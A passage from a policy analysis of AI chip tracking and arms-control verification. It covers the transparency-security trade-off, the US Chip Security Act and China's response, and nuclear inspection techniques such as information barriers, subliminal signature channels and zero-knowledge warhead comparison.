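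### Why rivals may refuse a deal that would help both

The same problem can prevent an agreement between rivals, even when both would save money by ending an arms race and each could prove it had stopped by letting the other inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because an inspector looking for banned weapons also learns other things.

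In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it not worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring must reveal so little that the monitoring state would not do better by breaking the deal and using what it had learned in an attack or an arms race.

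Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, secret cheating does not pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that monitors catch a round that fails.
- S is the deal's total value to the two states, compared with having no deal.
- G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than under punishment.
- k is the cost of trying.

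A state that cheats loses the benefits of the deal if monitors catch it. It also loses them if it succeeds, because the model assumes that other states quickly learn of the new weapons. Suppose each round of cheating has a 10 percent chance of success (λ = 0.1) and reduces the state's payoff by 1 (k), while the deal is worth 10 (S) and the new weapons are worth 60 (G). To deter cheating, the monitors then need to catch at least 44 percent of failed rounds. If the weapons are worth 80, they need to catch 67 percent, so a more decisive weapon requires closer monitoring. If access did not harm the host's security, the host could keep granting more of it until the monitors caught enough failed rounds.

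But access does create a security risk. Suppose the United States and China want to limit the size of training runs, and they rate inspectors' access from 0 to 10. The United States needs at least level 6 to detect Chinese cheating, which might mean chip counts, continuous power readings and surprise visits. China believes that anything above level 4 would expose its military computing. No level of access is acceptable to both countries, so no deal is possible.

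Suppose engineers replace the power log with a device that reports only whether a cluster stayed under the limit. If China can then tolerate level 7 access, any level from 6 to 7 will work. Better satellites could also let the United States detect cheating with only level 4 access. China would make the same calculation about American data centres, probably with different numbers.

### Evidence from past arms control

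Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, beginning with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If a government refused inspectors entry to a data hall, outsiders would similarly be unable to tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or only its intelligence service's files.

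Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were. China might refuse a full count of its chips for a similar reason, since the count could reveal shortages or dependence on smuggled hardware.

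In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections that protected other military secrets.

By this logic, a government loses little by declaring where its largest data centres are, because rivals can already see them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more worried, and considers the trade-off sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. The attacks of 2026 suggest that this concern applies more to capacity than to the location of big sites. Customer files and workload records reveal even more, including information that satellites can't provide.

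Coe and Vaynman's theory has weaknesses when applied to chips. They assume that enough access makes detection certain, and say that inspectors could in principle have watched every suspect site in Iraq. But inspectors could stand beside every rack in a data centre without knowing what the chips were computing, so certain detection might require more access than the model allows for. The model also leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman acknowledge would make a deal harder to sustain if they were common. False alarms could be common with chips, because broken chips stop reporting just as diverted ones do.

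The missile treaty raises a different objection. The new inspection rules reduced the risk to Soviet secrets, but the trade-off also became milder because Soviet leaders came to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. If political will affects how dangerous inspections seem, it is hard to show that the danger, rather than a lack of will, prevented earlier deals. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off explains.

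Hostility alone does not seem to rule out a deal. An analysis on War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calm periods, though it too stresses the balance between transparency and secrecy.

### Technology with both military and civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that the severity of the trade-off depends on two features of a technology. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. The harder this is, the more access inspectors need. The second is *integration*, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

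They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, and examined attempts to limit them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: deals with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: deals that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and space technology from 1970: almost no deals |

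Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite and repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions would disclose too much.

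Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone" for arms control, and they call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. The same model can serve a bank and an army, so seeing how it works could reveal secrets about both.

This prediction is weaker for chips than for AI software. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so they did not test the theory on chips. They expect that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen into the dead zone, and they note that no international agreement limits them. But they also say states had little to gain from limiting those technologies, so the lack of agreements does not show that verification was the obstacle. Chips are also much easier to count than software. According to the UN board, TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

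An agreement could also avoid having to distinguish military from civilian uses by limiting every training run above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to work out which trucks were for the army, but civilians would have lost the use of trucks too. A limit on all large training runs would do less harm to civilian uses, but it would still stop companies from training large models for medicine or science. The disclosure problem would also remain, because a data centre that trains a civilian model may also hold military work.

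Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies rather than which states possess them. Other states can observe an attack without access to the attacker's data centres, so this approach does not expose the secrets held there. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

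## The US chip-tracking bill and China's response

The United States has drafted rules on chip tracking without first reaching an agreement with China. The Chip Security Act would require a check that AI chips sold abroad have not gone to a forbidden country. In July 2025, long before Congress was close to passing the bill, Chinese regulators cited American plans for such tracking when they questioned Nvidia about backdoors.

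### From a location mandate to a choice of methods

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to an endorsement of the bill by FDD Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of a Washington think tank. The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

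The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Either way, the bill had support from both parties.

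In July, Senate leaders prepared to add the chip-tracking bill and two other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Attaching the three to the NDAA greatly improved their chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, the day Huang testified before Senator Tim Scott's committee, Scott gave the negotiators the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

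The US defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December, contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The bill was not yet law; the House Rules Committee was due to take it up on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

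Huizenga had drafted a detailed version for the House defence bill on 28 June, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed its terms before December, as earlier drafters had done. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the March text with the original and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The June wording loosened the bill further:

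| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within one year | Optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
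| Requiring the stronger mechanisms Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

### What exporters would have to do

The June amendment requires any covered chip exported to a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether it has been illegally diverted. The requirement also applies to chips re-exported from one foreign country to another or transferred within one. It covers chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or network switches. It places no duty on manufacturers, such as TSMC, that make chips to another company's design.

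Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site that the export approval names.
- Periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation Commerce considers reliable, confirming that every chip is accounted for.
- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

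The amendment calls the statements in the second group "attestations", but they are company declarations, not cryptographic reports signed by a chip. To use this option, an American company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore comply without continuously sending anyone location data.

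The later texts of the bill require some mechanism, but it need not be a location ping. News reports have often blurred this. Asianet Newsable's *US house panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, for example, describes the March version as mandating location verification, which was a requirement of the original bill. The later texts let Commerce choose the mechanism, and the June amendment lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could demand pings from a small reseller in Malaysia and accept a yearly declaration from Microsoft. Whether the law produces a tracking system would depend mostly on what Commerce chooses.

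The audit option is the easiest to abuse. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with advance warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A smuggler might also prepare with replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case. The amendment doesn't specify who picks the auditor, so Commerce would have to rule out "friendly" auditors in its regulations.

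If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress a first report by 29 July 2027 and proposed regulations by 27 September. The final rule would be due at the end of 2027, leaving about three months for public comment and revision. Commerce could take until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require them. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman wants supporters to press Commerce to move faster.

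The duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad that stay with the same user. Chips sold over several past years could remain outside the system until their owners replaced them. Commerce could ask about those chips under other powers, but the law would not require anyone to add a check to them.

### The data and the clause on kill switches

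The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a central database of each exported chip's location and current user. The department could also require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information. Rehman argues that the database should be mandatory because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify a treaty. But it would list owners and locations together, the combination most useful to a thief.

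The amendment leaves open who runs the landmark servers. Commerce, Nvidia or a contractor could run them, and the choice would determine whose network an intruder had to enter. Commerce must ask for public comment on how organisations should share the information securely. It must also explain in its proposed rules how they would apply in countries that have data-privacy laws or require data to stay within their borders.

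The requirement to report to the government is less certain than many descriptions of the bill suggest. The March version obliged Commerce to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may" include this requirement but doesn't have to. Both versions allow time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it. That would spare BIS many false alarms from broken chips, but unless the repair period is short, it would also give smugglers time to move on.

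The amendment provides that nothing in it may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same clause covers mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity, location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and any requirement for chips inside the United States.

Under this wording, the law would not oblige Commerce to demand a kill switch. That is weaker than a ban, which would forbid Commerce to require one under any authority and perhaps forbid companies to install one. The later assessments must also examine methods for the "prevention of unauthorized use", which goes further than detecting diversion. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the bill requires no kill switch today but does not rule one out for later. American supporters can answer that Commerce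 must put confidentiality and cybersecurity first when it develops stronger mechanisms, and must study whether they would add vulnerabilities. Those requirements are a safeguard for American companies, but Beijing cannot enforce them.

The bill also appears to cover the H200s that Nvidia sells legally to Chinese companies, because it applies to exports to every foreign country. The Commerce Department would have to choose a tracking mechanism for those chips too. Audits would need Beijing's consent, and pings would require chips in Chinese data centres to respond regularly to a server the United States trusts.

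### The argument over whether tracking works

The sponsors' first argument for the bill is about smuggling. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States should export advanced AI chips only if it can be confident that the Chinese military will not get them. The sponsors also expect tracking to help trade. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* summarises a passage in the bill on how better detection could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June amendment accordingly requires Commerce to consider recommending looser rules for chips that carry a mechanism, but does not promise any.

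The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, approaches chip tracking out of concern about the dangers of AI itself. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that governments should track high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material, so that terrorists and other reckless groups cannot build dangerous systems. By this reasoning, tracking would be worthwhile even if the rivalry with China ended. But the paper also recommends geofencing and periodic authorisation, which the bill's sponsors say they are not asking for. Critics who see location checks as a first step towards remote control can cite those recommendations.

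The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

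Foster sponsors the bill and is the only named witness to those conversations, so his account alone would be weak evidence. Nvidia's actions make it more believable. When the company announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Less than a year later, Nvidia made the software mandatory for GPU rental companies outside the United States.

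The association's objection is still partly right. A feature can be technically possible but untested against people determined to defeat it, and most of Fleet Intelligence's first users had no reason to lie about where their machines were. But the objection is weaker against the later versions of the bill than against the original, because companies that distrust pings could ask Commerce to accept audits, which are feasible.

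Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a timing check needs. As Nvidia described it in 2025, customers install a small program on their own servers that sends readings such as power use and utilisation to an online dashboard. Nvidia said that participation was voluntary and that the software could not change how a GPU ran, but participation is now compulsory for the foreign rental companies. A location requirement could work without these readings, but if the compulsory version sends them, Nvidia's servers could hold power logs that reveal when training runs take place at these companies, some of which compete with Nvidia's customers.

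Nvidia also announced a new compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. The company did all this three days before Huang's Senate hearing. It may have hoped to show Congress that a law was unnecessary, or to make sure Commerce would accept its existing software if the law passed. Either outcome would leave Nvidia in charge of the data. The practical weakness of a private scheme as an enforcement tool is that Nvidia can change or drop it without asking anyone.

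### The H20 summons

Nvidia made the H20, a weakened chip, to meet American limits on sales to China. The US government stopped its export in April 2025, then told Nvidia in mid-July that it would grant licences. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

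The regulator gave two reasons. It noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, a clear reference to proposals like the Chip Security Act. It also said that American AI experts had described the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as already mature. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 had such a function.

Nvidia denied it the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later it published its broader case against kill switches, which cites the Clipper chip. Telling Beijing that tracking was dangerous made it harder for Nvidia to offer tracking to Washington. Fleet Intelligence avoids this conflict because the customer installs it as ordinary software, so Nvidia can still say that the chip itself has no backdoor.

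A Chinese regulator has no independent way to confirm a denial from the seller, so a denial could not have settled the matter. For the same reason, the regulator may have been sincere even though it produced no evidence. But the proposed American law could not have affected the H20s already in China, because Congress had not passed it. A check designed to find smuggled chips would also have had little purpose on a chip that Washington allowed China to buy.

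Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in suspect shipments. Its sources described a 2024 case with large trackers on the boxes of Dell servers and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Smugglers already knew about such trackers, and an affidavit in a criminal case from that month quoted a message telling an accomplice to look carefully for one.

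The report showed that American agencies sometimes conceal tracking devices in exported hardware. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as proof of American surveillance. The trackers were separate devices that a buyer could find by opening the machine, so they are not evidence that every H20 has a hidden function. They still make it harder for American officials to dismiss China's fear as unfounded.

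### Limits on what Chinese companies may buy

Chinese officials then discouraged purchases, mostly through private guidance that recipients described to reporters. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

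The H200 is far more powerful than either of those Nvidia chips, and Beijing treated it less consistently. In January 2026, just as Washington relaxed its own rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large internet companies. Reuters has reported a stock of H200s in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. Those chips could be waiting for Chinese approval, for a buyer or for an American condition to be met, so the stock alone is weak evidence of a Chinese ban.

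### Security fears or industrial policy

Either motive would lead Beijing to restrict American chips, so we cannot infer the motive from the restrictions alone. How officials applied the restrictions is better evidence.

The security explanation fits the early focus on government work. A ministry has more to lose from a leak or a shutdown than an online shop, and a cautious official would not wait for proof of either risk. The explanation also fits the timing of the summons. Chinese companies had been buying H20s since 2024 without such public alarm, but in 2025 American lawmakers openly proposed tracking.

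Other details fit industrial policy better than a security motive. The rule for state-funded data centres reportedly covers all foreign AI chips, whether or not anyone suspects a particular model. Officials also approved H200s for large companies that hold data on hundreds of millions of people, which is hard to explain if they believed Nvidia's hardware was compromised. The approvals make more sense if officials wanted to give the leading developers the computing power they needed while reserving other demand for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Officials may still have had security concerns, because they might accept a risk in a private company that they would refuse in a ministry.

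American officials also gave Beijing both an economic and a security reason to favour its own suppliers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then moved against the H20. According to Techkoll, Huang made a milder version of the argument at his December 2026 hearing, saying that China should have access to older technology so that it remains dependent on American infrastructure. That dependence would be a security risk for China because its suppliers could cut it off.

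Industrial policy seems to explain why the restrictions are so broad, while security fears help explain where they began and gave officials a justification that buyers could not easily dispute. If so, better safeguards in American chips would change Beijing's policy only a little. Proof that the H200 had no backdoor would remove one objection to buying it, but would not change Huawei's interest in winning those customers.

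Beijing's reaction to the bill itself supports the same conclusion. As the three measures moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) all concern trade and Chinese companies, and none mentions backdoors. This is only modest evidence about the tracking provisions, because the other two bills restrict sales outright and an embassy would naturally lead with trade.

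### Rare earths: a control China has already copied

China has copied the American practice of applying export controls to some foreign-made goods, but it has not publicly adopted a system like the one in the Chip Security Act. For years the United States has claimed authority over foreign-made goods if they contain enough American parts or if a foreign factory makes them with American technology, which is how it can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to Huawei.

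On 9 October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry announced a similar rule for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking. Companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The rule also covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

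The rule gave Beijing a strong bargaining position because China refines most of the world's rare earths. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, the ministry suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026. Its main provisions had not yet taken effect. The rule would return after that date unless Beijing extended the suspension. As part of the same truce, the United States suspended one of its own new export rules for a year. China's earlier licensing requirements for several rare earths stayed in place.

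This is good evidence that China will copy an American legal tool when it has something others need. It is weaker evidence that China would do the same with chip tracking, because China dominates rare earths but has no comparable hold over AI chips. A Malaysian company that disliked a Chinese tracking rule could buy from Nvidia instead. The rule would give China more bargaining power if Huawei exported more chips.

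### Remote access in inverters and buses

Western governments already have the same worry about Chinese equipment that Beijing has about Nvidia's chips. Solar inverters, which convert current from solar panels for the grid, usually connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update them. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese inverters. Its sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many inverters contained the devices, and nobody has shown that the devices were there for sabotage.

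The same report described an actual use of remote access. In November 2024, inverters in the United States and elsewhere stopped working after a command from China, during a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The case suggests that a foreign supplier can switch off equipment through an ordinary maintenance connection, and may do so for reasons unrelated to war. Also in November 2024, Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese manufacturers' remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

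Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, ran a more careful test. In 2025 it drove a new bus by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older Dutch one into a mine, where no outside signal could interfere. Yutong could access its bus's battery and power control system over a mobile connection for updates and diagnosis. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, use this connection to stop the bus. The Dutch bus had no such connection. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and Ruter could cut the connection by removing the SIM card.

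In these cases, engineers found an ability or a suspicious part, but only the inverter shutdown involved actual use. The Yutong bus had the ability because remote updates save a trip to the garage, and AI chips similarly accept signed firmware updates. A buyer who removes the connection gains protection but gives up quick security fixes. If a chip has to answer a landmark server, disconnecting it also makes it fail its location check.

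### If Huawei's exported chips reported to China

There is no public evidence that Huawei's AI chips send their locations to Beijing, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose Huawei sells 1,000 chips to a Malaysian data centre and requires each one to respond to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur every day. China could give the same reasons for this as the United States, such as wanting to know whether the buyer had passed the chips to an American laboratory for study or resold them to a customer Beijing had not approved.

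The method would be the same as the American one, but Washington would probably object. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so American officials would assume that Beijing could read Huawei's logs. Malaysian officials might reply that US courts and agencies can also demand records from Nvidia. The two legal systems differ a great deal in how a company can resist such a demand, but that difference may reassure a foreign ministry less than it would an American lawyer, because the ministry has little say in either system.

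Tracking could also expose the Malaysian company to Washington. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. If American intelligence broke into Huawei's location database, it would find a list of companies that had ignored the warning. American critics of the Chip Security Act fear the reverse, that tracking American chips would expose their buyers to Beijing.

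If Huawei also added a permit system, Beijing could threaten to stop the data centre during a dispute, and Washington would have little basis to object if it had already required permits in Nvidia's chips. This is the best argument for keeping kill switches out of American law, and the argument would be stronger if Congress replaced "construed to direct" with a plain prohibition. But China might still use kill switches even if the United States did not, since the supplier that cut off the inverters did not need an American precedent.

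### What third countries can do

Countries that buy chips from both sides would bear much of the burden of this rivalry, and the bill offers them little. The Commerce Department must consider their data laws and may later recommend easier access to chips. But the department could also add any country to the list of forbidden destinations, which otherwise covers only countries under a US arms embargo. The amendment does not give the buyer's government a role in running the landmarks or a right to see what the United States records about sites on its territory.

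Some governments have begun to act on their own. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transit high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. The permit lets Malaysia check shipments under its own law and show Washington that it takes smuggling seriously. But it depends on honest declarations, and Malaysia was still covered by the American licensing rule of November 2026.

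Malaysia is also building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to a headline in Techkoll on 9 December 2026. Buying from both sides would protect a country if either supplier cut it off, as long as each system could do the essential work alone, but it would not keep information private. If both suppliers required location checks, two foreign governments could learn where Malaysia's chips were, and an intruder would have two databases to attack.

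## How nuclear inspection handled equipment neither side trusted

If the United States and China agreed to monitor each other's chips, they would need equipment that both trusted. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host must keep its design secret. A radiation detector could confirm that the warhead is real, but its full readings would also reveal the design.

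### Two demands on one device

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes what each side needs from a shared measuring device. *Authentication* is how the inspector becomes confident that the device reports the true state of the object, and *certification* is how the host makes sure that the device reveals nothing secret. Certification in this sense is unrelated to the digital certificates used to verify a chip's key.

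Either demand is fairly easy to meet alone. An inspector could bring a trusted detector and read everything it recorded, or a host could build a box that shows only a green light. Meeting both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, in case the other has altered it.

A device supplied by the host protects the host's secrets, but it could contain a "hidden switch" that makes it work correctly in tests and give false answers in use. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that performance tests will not detect such a switch. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, told Princeton University (2019) that a host who also controls the inspection site can build "a machine that always gives you a green light". He recalls that Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s saw only a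 green light on a radiation detector. One inspector said this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

If the inspector supplies the device, the readings are more believable, but the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter or memory. MacArthur and colleagues say that most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work this way, with equipment that the inspecting side designs and builds. This is easier for the host to accept for ordinary nuclear material, such as spent reactor fuel, than for a warhead.

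### A hidden message in a signature

An inspector's device can leak secrets even if the host reads every message it sends. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Ross Anderson describes the plan in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000.

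Each silo would contain a sealed sensor that reported whether a missile was there. A Soviet-built module would sign the report, so Moscow could tell that the Americans hadn't forged it. The Americans would read each report before passing it on, to check that it contained only a yes or no. If Moscow received more than 100 "missile" reports from the 1,000 silos, it would know the United States had broken the limit.

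Gustavus Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which was helping to design the hardware. He realised that the signature could carry extra information. If the module can produce two valid signatures for the message "missile present", the Americans will accept either. But Moscow can agree with the module's designers that the first signature means 0 and the second means 1. The choice between them carries one bit that the Americans cannot see.

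A choice among four valid signatures carries two bits, and a choice among 1,024 carries ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so Moscow could have used the reports to learn where every missile was.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explained how to build a one-bit version of the hidden channel. The sender has two secret keys, and signatures made with either pass the same public check. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, signs the message with each to find out which one the sender used. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel is as hard as breaking the cipher. Simmons also showed that in some digital signature schemes the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

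One widely used scheme, the Digital Signature Algorithm, mixes a new random number into every signature, so each message has an enormous number of valid signatures. Anderson's chapter explains that a dishonest device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the hidden message. That takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer. The remedy is a scheme such as RSA, in a form that allows only one valid signature per message.

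The National Security Agency thought the attack would work in theory but would be easy to prevent, according to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than the flaw. The mathematics holds regardless of the history, which depends heavily on Simmons's own recollections. A reader of the blog doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles as Simmons described.

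A device that monitors AI chips and is allowed to report only "under the limit" could also hide a data centre's power readings in its digital signatures. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the signature scheme as well as the wording of the messages.

### Information barriers

An information barrier lets a detector make a full, secret measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passed. It combines hardware, software and rules about who may touch the equipment.

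Some barriers check *attributes*, such as whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. A host who knows the thresholds knows which fakes will pass. Other barriers compare the object with a *template*, a recorded measurement of a warhead that the inspector already trusts. Templates are harder to fool and can distinguish one type of warhead from another, but the recording is secret and has to be stored.

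Even a yes-or-no display can leak information. Tolk gives the example of a detector that finishes counting quickly, which suggests a strong radiation source. An inspector with a watch could learn something the display was meant to hide. Giving every measurement the same fixed length would remove that clue.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the prototypes. Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing one of the first in the late 1980s. For the Trilateral Initiative, a project between the United States, Russia and the IAEA, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes using five computers. Britain and Norway began working together in 2007. Their first device detected cobalt-60, which stood in for weapons material, and they designed a second to measure the ratio of two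 kinds of plutonium.

After thirty years of this work, no system had satisfied both the host and the inspector. The host had to be willing to let the device measure classified objects, and the inspector had to have high confidence in the result, which might require access to the device afterwards. Kütt and Glaser attribute this to distrust of the electronics that process the data. A barrier hides the secret reading from the inspector, who then has to trust a computer that may be too complex to check.

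### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, explains the logic with marbles. A host wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags held the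 same number, but the inspector cannot work out that number without knowing how many marbles were in the buckets at the start.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a version that uses neutrons instead of marbles. The inspection would work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the total count that every detector should show at the end, called N_max.
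2. In private, the host preloads each detector with N_max minus the number of neutrons that would reach it through a genuine warhead.
3. The inspector randomly decides which set of preloaded detectors to use with the trusted reference warhead and which to use with the object under test.
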